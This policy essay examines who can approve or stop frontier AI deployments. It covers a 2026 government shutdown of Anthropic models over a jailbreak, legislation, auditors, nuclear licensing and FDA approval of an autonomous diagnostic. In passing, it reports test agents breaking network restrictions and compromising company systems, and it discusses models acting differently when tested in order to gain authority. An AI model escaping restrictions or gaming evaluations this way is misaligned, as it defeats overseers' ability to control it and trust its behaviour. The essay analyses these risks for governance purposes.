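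Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The formal order came only at 5:21 p.m., in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The Miami Herald reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

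If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, down to the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the finding, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. People on the government's side complained mostly about the company's attitude. One told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

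The models came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also promised officials earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power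 to help test them.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post on X, which said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The review had been voluntary four weeks earlier. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would now have to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

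### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports of sensitive technology. Rules under the act let the department tell a single company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule, as Lawfare explains. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

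An AI model that people use over the internet fits these export rules badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas his order covered every foreign national. Commerce also needed an export to control. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but Commerce's guidance treats a release as revealing the technology itself, for example by handing over source code. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which stay on American servers.

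Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal the technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay cites a precedent that weakens this argument. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release. Lawfare's analysis, written before the letter became public, was more favorable to the government and found its legal framework at least plausible on its face.

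The legal category also limited what the government could stop. The order cut off access to Mythos for Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not prevent American employees from using the model in the company's own research. A control on who may use the product does little to prevent a company from handing AI research over to AI agents.

### Who decided, and on what grounds

Lutnick signed the letter, so the decision was formally his. But it began with a complaint to the Treasury Secretary, who already knew about Mythos because large US banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Amazon reached him because its chief executive was on the right call. Nobody had settled in advance who should receive such a warning, or how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government acted.

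The government did not publish its reasons either. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg obtained it and printed it on June 16. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent him twelve questions, including which evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who in the administration would make that decision (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that one of the four, Jay Obernolte, had already drafted a bipartisan AI bill, the Great American AI Act, with Lori Trahan.

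Anthropic complied with the order and had not sued by the time a customer did, eleven days later. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software firm with Canadian developers, sued in federal court in Washington (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). One of its arguments was that using a model through the cloud is not a release of technology. The government lifted the controls a week later.

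An elected government has a better claim to stop a model than an evaluator or a competitor, because it answers to the people the model could harm. Keeping a security hole secret for a while is also defensible if officials explain themselves privately to elected representatives, as Lazar allows. But in this case, members of Congress from both parties were still asking for the legal basis six days later. The government probably had the standing to act, but it is doubtful that Congress had given it this particular power, and hardly anyone outside the administration could check.

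Anthropic took a similar position, with more self-interest, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly every release in the industry, because no developer knows how to make a model that resists all jailbreaks.

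### The powers on paper

No federal statute sets up a process for outsiders to approve or stop a frontier AI company's next step. Instead, in September 2026 the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, after an incident unrelated to a model release. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

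The companies committed to controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to empowering the staff who oversee them, to outside assessments, and to an independent board-level committee that reviews internal reports on the controls. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump still opposed federal legislation at the time.

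State laws on frontier AI are binding, but in California and New York a developer needs nobody's permission to release a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In both states the attorney general can sue for penalties. Helen Toner, head of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board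 member, told Axios that these two laws and one passed in Illinois were a good first step.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which makes developers of the largest general-purpose models assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the duties apply to models on the market, so they leave out most of what a company does with a model internally.

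In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make company safety frameworks a federal requirement. The tougher Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without taking part would face a fine of at least a million dollars a day, but the bill sets no standard that a system must meet. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is also before the House. At the end of September, Duball reports, Congress was at an impasse, and Speaker Mike Johnson said rapid progress in AI had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

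Anthropic has written a bill too. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already in Congress. In June, a court hearing would have given Anthropic the chance it lacked to see the evidence and answer it. But a danger that officials can prove is imminent may already be too close, and small expansions that add up slowly would never meet the test.

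| Measure | Who decides | Before or after release | On what evidence | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls of June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | After, in this case | A jailbreak report from Amazon; no published evaluation | Anyone with standing to sue; a customer did |
| Joint Commitment (voluntary) | The company | Continuous monitoring | Internal reports and outside assessments | Nobody, since no outsider can enforce it |
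| California and New York laws | The company; the attorney general can seek penalties | Company publishes by release; state acts afterwards | The company's own framework and incident reports | The company, as defendant in court |
| EU AI Act | The company; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly after | Company documents and the Commission's evaluations | The company, in the EU courts |
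| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938, bill) | Department of Energy runs the tests; deployment without them is illegal | Before | Code, data, weights and test results | The developer, presumably in the ordinary courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | Whenever the danger is imminent | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | The company, in the same proceedings |

The people who bear the risk have no formal role in any of these decisions. Developers can contest a restriction, but people who think a release should not have gone ahead have no equivalent procedure except suing after harm occurs.

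Most of these powers also apply at or after release. Toner argues that release is a poor checkpoint because companies have strong commercial reasons to launch fast and will press evaluators to hurry. Models can also do damage before release, as the OpenAI incident showed. She proposes that assessors regularly examine the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. That timing seems right to me, but an assessor with no power to halt anything would be in the same position as METR.

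### Private verifiers

Governments may not have the staff to do such assessments themselves. One alternative is an independent verification organisation, a private body that checks AI systems under a government licence. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the basic scheme under the name "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum tolerable level of some risk, and licenses private organisations that can show their methods achieve them. Each developer must hire a licensed organisation but can choose which one. The government audits the organisations and withdraws the licence of any that is too lenient with its clients.

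A softer approach is to make verification voluntary and reward it. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if a state-approved body had certified them. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would let evaluators work without a license.

One objection to outside verifiers is that the developer pays them. A verifier that gives its clients failing results will lose them to a more lenient competitor. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated, and before 2008 they gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count an outside checker as independent only if the company neither pays it nor has any authority over it. Licensing helps only if the government can spot lenient verifiers, which takes much of the expertise it was trying to outsource. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.,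 2026) begins with the observation that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Those outsiders currently include most of the officials who would have to oversee the verifiers.

There is decent evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and other economists ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and had their readings spot-checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A levy on AI developers could fund verifiers in the same way. The comparison is limited, because a second inspector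 can check a smokestack reading, but no equivalent instrument can measure whether an AI agent will behave well next year.

Even a perfectly independent verifier only certifies whether an AI system meets a threshold. If a law made that certificate a condition of release, the legislature, or an agency answerable to it, would first have to set the threshold.

### A named person, a stop and two clocks

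In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control of AI by giving it away, "one delegation at a time", in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. For them, control means that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt it while that still makes a difference, and that those people answer for failing to do so. An audit or a published warning does not count as control under this definition.

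The first of three proposed measures is a named person for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the step. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary that names the decision-maker but protects the objectors. If something went seriously wrong, reviewers would check whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing. They should not fault a reasonable decision for a bad outcome. Otherwise executives would learn to avoid risky decisions, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

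The record has to cover earlier decisions as well as releases, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because those choices may make a release inevitable. Such a record is the best answer so far to the kind of drift that occurred at the benefits office.

The second measure is a supervisor with the authority to stop the work. The third is publishing both how long the company takes to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it. When building gets faster and checking does not, the gap shows how much the company is releasing or using on trust. METR's team needed 11 weeks to study one question inside Anthropic, and the June executive order allowed up to a month for a government review. The third measure will need a definition of "checked", since a company could shorten the checking time by checking less.

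A company's account of its arrangements answers this question only if it includes an identifiable decision owner, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process. They add that the number of stops is a poor measure, and that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative.

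The June shutdown passes part of this test, since Lutnick's name was on the order and the stop plainly worked. But stock exchanges, one of the paper's models, decide in advance how far prices must fall before they halt trading, so that nobody has to choose a level in a panic. The government instead chose its threshold on a Friday afternoon, between a phone call and a letter. The Joint Commitment has the opposite weakness, since it provides for audits and oversight in calm conditions but gives no outsider the power to order a stop.

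For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication, which a single laboratory could begin without waiting for its rivals. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop a laboratory's next step would come later, followed by a law. A laboratory gives up little by publishing, because publication reveals who decides without revealing how to build anything. They admit that publication also changes little by itself, because the name on a record is "decoration" if the record can lead to no consequence.

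### Limits that the companies would set together

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, because competition puts a company that slows down alone at a disadvantage. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each one. According to The Next Web's report that month, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction.

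Perplexity is attractive because a supervisor could check it against a limit fixed beforehand. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A cap on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour and can make it better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its agents took over more of the work. That is a serious flaw in a limit meant to govern how much AI systems may do, and it suggests measuring the work itself, as Anthropic does when it estimates the share of its research that AI leads.

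A better yardstick would not settle who judges the safeguards. Companies judging each other's safeguards would have the expertise and a strong motive to catch a cheating rival. But they would all gain from a limit that is not too strict, and none has a mandate from the people who would bear the risk. An agreement among the companies could still be worth having. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the supervised banks, and that legislators made it binding only later.

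## What can staged nuclear licensing teach about approving AI in steps?

Altman and Brockman propose a form of staged approval in which each step needs its own permission, based on evidence from the step before. American regulators have licensed nuclear reactors roughly this way since the 1950s. A company needs separate permission to build a reactor and to run it, then raises the power gradually, testing as it goes.

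### From an empty site to full power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five commissioners and a large technical staff, makes the licensing decisions. A company that wants to build a plant files a safety analysis covering the design, the site and possible accidents. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains that the staff check this analysis against the regulations, while the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, reviews it separately and reports to the commissioners. A licensing board of one lawyer and two technical experts must hold a public hearing before the NRC can issue a construction permit. Members of the public can make statements at the hearing or petition to take part as full parties.

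The company applies for an operating licence once the design is final. The staff and the advisory committee review the plant again, along with its operating and emergency procedures, but this time there is a hearing only if someone whose interests are at stake asks for one. A federal regulation, *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license*, requires the Commission to find that the company has substantially completed the plant as permitted and is technically qualified to run it, and that there is "reasonable assurance" of public safety.

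While such a hearing is under way, the company can ask to load fuel and run the reactor at up to 1% of full power, purely for testing, and then at higher levels short of full power. If nobody objects, the NRC's director of reactor regulation makes the safety findings and issues a licence for the tests. If someone objects, the hearing's presiding officer must first hear the objection and rule on the disputed points. A reactor at 1% builds up far less radioactive material than one in normal operation, so engineers can find faults while there is little radioactive material that could escape. Once it has a full licence, the operator still raises power in steps, usually pausing for tests at several levels, while NRC inspectors watch.

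### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated reactors at the time, but it also had the job of encouraging private companies to build them. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the official history, describes what happened when the two jobs conflicted.

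A small experimental breeder had partly melted during a test the previous November. In June the AEC's safety advisers reported that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the Detroit reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. Harvey Brooks, who chaired their fast-reactor subcommittee, wanted a prototype first because he thought new technology always produced surprises, often in apparently trivial details. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although his agency had not yet decided on the permit. The commission voted 3–1 for the permit and issued it on August 4. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before satisfying itself on safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

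Three unions challenged the permit. They argued that the AEC had to make its full safety finding before construction, because once the company had spent a large sum, the agency could not be relied on to disregard it. An appeals court set the permit aside, but in June 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court restored it by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*.

Justice William Brennan reasoned that Congress had plainly set out separate steps, in which a company got a permit, built the reactor and then asked to operate it. The AEC's regulation allowed construction to start on a more tentative finding, that the agency had enough information for reasonable assurance about a reactor "of the general type proposed". Brennan thought it sensible to postpone the definitive finding because reactors were changing fast, and building one might solve problems that looked insoluble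 on paper. He also noted that the congressional committee overseeing the AEC knew of the practice and had never tried to change it.

Brennan answered that the law barred the AEC from considering the money spent on construction, and that the company was building at its own risk. The project still faced a public safety report, a hearing if the unions wanted one, and review by the courts. Each increase in the reactor's power would then need another public hearing. The Court would not assume that the AEC would exceed its authority.

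Justice William Douglas, in a dissent joined by Hugo Black, thought this overlooked how agencies behave. He wrote that "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant," and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive project that proves useless.

### Was the worry sound?

The Court settled what the AEC was allowed to consider, but officials who obey a ban on weighing the investment can still be influenced by it when they interpret ambiguous evidence. Strauss had accepted his invitation before the company broke ground.

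The later record mostly supports Douglas. The anti-nuclear group NIRS says that the NRC has never denied a licence to a utility that chose to finish its reactor. The closest it came was in January 1984, when a licensing board turned down the Byron plant in Illinois over doubts about its contractors' work. An appeal board reopened the case, and the plant had a licence before the end of the year. However, NIRS also says that the hearings exposed safety flaws, and that a few utilities cancelled their plans because fixing the flaws would have cost too much. The money already spent on reactors seems to have made outright refusals very rare, but the regulator's demands still had an effect.

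The Detroit reactor got its licences. According to the NRC's *Fermi* page, it ran at low power for its first couple of years and received its high-power licence in December 1965. In October 1966, as the operators were raising the power, a zirconium plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies began to melt. The operators shut the reactor down and there was no abnormal release of radiation, but it took almost four years to restart. A loose plate is just the sort of trivial detail that Brooks had in mind. Ten years of reviews and hearings had not prevented the accident, but it happened while the reactor was still well short of full power.

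### Two remedies

Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The company must submit a nearly complete safety case before construction, and the licence lists the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass, along with their pass marks. The NRC announces the planned start at least 180 days before the first fuel goes in. Anyone who wants a hearing at that point must show that the plant has missed or will miss one of the pass marks.

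The combined licence largely answers Douglas's objection, because the safety decision comes before the money is spent. It also answers industry witnesses who told Congress in 1954 that it was unfair to let a company build a reactor and then forbid the company to run it. But the public loses most of its chance to raise unforeseen problems. The arrangement also works only if the design is mature enough for the tests to be written in advance, and the Detroit breeder's was not. Even now, 98% of operating American plants got their licences by the two-step route, according to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*.

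The other remedy was to split the AEC, which Senator Clinton Anderson suggested in 1956, right after the Detroit permit. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the AEC's handling of the case made it look like an overzealous promoter and started a credibility problem that grew as nuclear power became more controversial. Congress acted only after the 1973 oil embargo gave it another reason, the desire for a strong energy research agency. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), presented the bill as a way to promote more efficient management. President Ford signed the act on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over regulation, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

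### The same stages for an AI system

The benefits office could have used a version of this procedure instead of drifting into automatic refusals.

| Stage | Closest nuclear step | Evidence needed to begin | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited trial: the system processes closed cases and its answers affect nobody | Construction permit | The developer's tests, and written pass marks for all the later stages | The head of the agency |
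| Supervised use: the system proposes, a caseworker decides | Fuel loading and low-power tests | Error rates from the trial for each type of claimant, checked by an outside auditor | The head of the agency, after publishing the audit |
| Unsupervised use: the system refuses claims by itself | Full-power operation | How often caseworkers caught deliberately planted errors, and how often appeals succeeded | A body outside the agency, with powers from the legislature |
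| Wider use: another benefit or region | A new licence for a new site | Fresh tests on the new claimants, and a list of what differs from the first use | The same outside body, deciding again |

The approver changes at the third stage because a wrong refusal harms someone outside the agency, while the agency saves money each time it refuses a claim. Claimants' groups should be able to demand a hearing at that stage, as a reactor's neighbours can.

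The most useful thing to borrow is the default that a reactor stays at its permitted power until somebody approves more. The office's system instead gained authority whenever nobody objected. Construction permits also expire if the builder misses the completion date, and permission for a trial could lapse the same way.

In the benefits office, the loss of caseworkers makes an expansion harder to refuse than the money already spent on software does. If half of them have left by the time someone proposes automatic refusals, rejecting the proposal means hiring and training replacements. Approval of the first two stages should therefore require the office to keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

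A frontier AI company's big investment is the training run. A review at release comes after the company has spent that money, so the reviewers face the momentum that Douglas described. The equivalent of a construction permit would be an approval before a large training run, with the tests for internal use and release set at the same time. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining shows that a company can stop at that point, though Anthropic did so by its own choice.

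### Where the comparison breaks

A reactor stays largely the same after the NRC licenses it. Its owner can make small changes without the agency's permission but must apply to make significant ones. The supplier of an AI system can replace the underlying model overnight, and the office using it may not notice. An approval for AI would have to specify the version it covers and which changes would end the approval, or cover planned changes in advance, as medical regulators have begun to do.

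Unlike reactors, AI models also often recognise a test and may behave differently because of it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, passing emissions tests but exceeding the limits on the road. This is the most serious flaw in the comparison with nuclear licensing, because staged approval relies on behaviour at one stage to predict behaviour at the next. Auditing a random sample of real decisions helps, since those files look like any others, but it would not expose a system that behaved well at every stage in order to gain more authority.

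The NRC can certify a standard reactor design for 15 years, but each plant still needs its own licence, partly because safety depends so much on the site. AI approval could work the same way, with one certification for the model and a separate authorization for each use. But a thousand offices might adopt the same system in a month, far faster than anyone builds reactors, and an error in it would affect all of them at once. Regulators would probably have to review the first few uses closely and limit how quickly the rest could follow.

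Nuclear engineers can also measure temperature, pressure and radiation dose, and they largely agree on the safe limits. Wrongful refusals can be counted once someone defines them, but we have no comparable measure for an AI agent that directs a company's research. Reactor engineers did not always agree either. In 1956, Brooks was about 95% confident in his view of how far further experiments could settle the Detroit reactor's safety, while some committee members were only 50% confident. The AEC used stages partly because it did not yet know enough, so the lack of agreed measures for AI is a reason to take smaller steps.

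### The cost of asking permission

Licensing can be slow. The NRC took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to grant the combined licence for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its design for certification. The technical review then took about three and a half years. Delay also harms safety when the alternative to a reactor is a coal plant, whose pollution kills people in normal operation.

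Part 53, a new, optional set of licensing rules for all types of reactor, is meant to reduce these costs. It took effect on April 29, 2026. NRC officials expect it to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, according to NEI Magazine. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports the NRC's estimate of the net savings as $152 million or $203 million, depending on the discount rate. That is modest for an industry in which the two Vogtle reactors cost more than $30 billion, which suggests that faster reviews are a stronger reason for reform than lower fees.

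Time matters even more with AI because frontier companies replace their best models every few months. A three-year review would approve a model that was already outdated. This is a strong objection to reviewing frontier models at the NRC's pace, but a benefits office has no pressing need for the newest model.

### Weakening a regulator without abolishing it

Congress and the White House have both pushed the NRC to move faster, in different ways. The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88–2 in 2024, told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors. A legislature that creates a regulator is entitled to tell it to consider benefits as well as dangers.

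Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, went much further. It set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors and enforced it by capping the fees the NRC can collect, so a slow review costs the agency money. It also ordered the NRC to completely rewrite its regulations and to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose predecessors had objected to the Detroit reactor, to the legal minimum. In June, Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without alleging misconduct. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to "refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development". That is close to the job Congress took away from the regulator in 1974.

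The NRC has moved quickly since then. It finished Part 53 more than a year before the legal deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel thinks may be its most consequential in a generation (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In July and August alone, the agency put out eight proposed rules for comment (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*). Opponents of a rule have much less chance of examining it properly when seven others are also open.

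In October the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still identify any differences from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety, and that the NRC will still evaluate each project independently. Reusing good data is sensible, but the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so the NRC will now rely more on evidence from an agency that promotes the industry it regulates. The NRC will also be working to a deadline, and its commissioners have seen a colleague dismissed.

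The stages remain, and Part 53 still has a separate operating licence after construction (eCFR, *§ 53.1387 Issuance of operating licenses*). But the changes affected how free the people who decide at each stage are to say no. A law setting up staged approval for AI could protect some of that freedom by giving approvers fixed terms and funding that does not depend on their speed, and by treating a missed deadline as a refusal.

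## How does a medical regulator approve an AI that diagnoses without a doctor?

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, let a company sell IDx-DR, a diagnostic program whose results no specialist has to check. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Doctors can treat the disease if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR gives a result within minutes during an ordinary clinic visit. The company applied on January 12 and received permission on April 11.

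### Nine hundred patients in ten clinics

The FDA could move fast because the evidence already existed. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the program after four hours of training. During the same visit, a certified photographer took wider and more detailed images. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the program's answer, and the program was judged against their majority verdict.

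IDx paid for the trial, but the FDA advised on the design and the targets. An outside contractor locked the software before the first patient arrived and kept the results from the company until the end. This addresses much of the usual complaint that self-certification lets the maker control the evidence.

Both the experts and the program could assess the images of 819 participants. The program caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy. After a statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%. It also correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. The trial had deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, and after correcting for that, the program's specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%.

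The formal statistical test was easier to pass than those targets suggest, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. The margin of error on sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not establish that the true figure is above 85%. The program did, however, catch every case of the most advanced form of the disease. In earlier studies of different patients, ophthalmologists found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale.

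A nearly identical version of the program had scored 97% on a laboratory collection of images, so a regulator relying on that figure would have expected the program to miss 3 sick patients in 100. In the clinics it missed about 13. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to a stricter standard for the correct diagnosis, photographs taken by novices and a less selective group of patients.

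### What the permission covers

Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, lists the limits on the program's use. Clinics may use it on adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with photographs from one camera, the Topcon NW400. It screens only for retinopathy, not for glaucoma, which is also more common in people with diabetes. The label must warn that the program provides a "screening diagnosis only".

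Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) explains that the program either detects more than mild retinopathy, in which case the patient should see an eye specialist, or does not, in which case the patient should be tested again in a year. If the photographs are too poor for the program to tell, the clinic has to retest or refer the patient.

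The program's decision authority is narrow. It decides what the photographs show, and a doctor still passes on the result and advises the patient. A specialist examines everyone the program flags before they get any treatment. A wrong "clear" is the dangerous error, since the patient may go home with a disease that needed attention. The FDA accepted that risk because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and a repeat test gives another chance to find it.

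The FDA certifies the program and permits its sale. A doctor still has to order the test before the program can diagnose a particular patient, and the patient can decline. The FDA's limits on the program's use bind the company more than the doctor, because American law generally lets doctors use a legally sold device on patients outside its stated use.

### Who answers for a missed case

A doctor is normally responsible for misreading a test, but a family doctor who uses IDx-DR cannot fairly be held responsible for a reading she was never trained to check. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 paper, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, an arrangement the paper calls exceptional.

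The FDA did not require this. Its conditions for the device cover testing, training, software changes and labelling, but not compensation. Another manufacturer could leave the risk with the clinic, and patients would have no say. The chain of authorization also ends in a company, which conflicts with the view that it must end in a responsible human. That seems tolerable here, because the company built the program, can correct it and can pay compensation.

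### Approving changes in advance

The FDA authorized a particular version of IDx-DR, on the condition that the company have a protocol defining which changes were big enough to require returning to the agency. The company did return, and Innolitics lists another clearance in June 2021 and one more a year later.

Repeated reviews are awkward for software whose makers keep retraining it, so in December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the main American law on food, drugs and devices. Under *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer does not have to file a new application for a change that follows a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has already approved. The FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot win approval for a poor product by promising to improve it.

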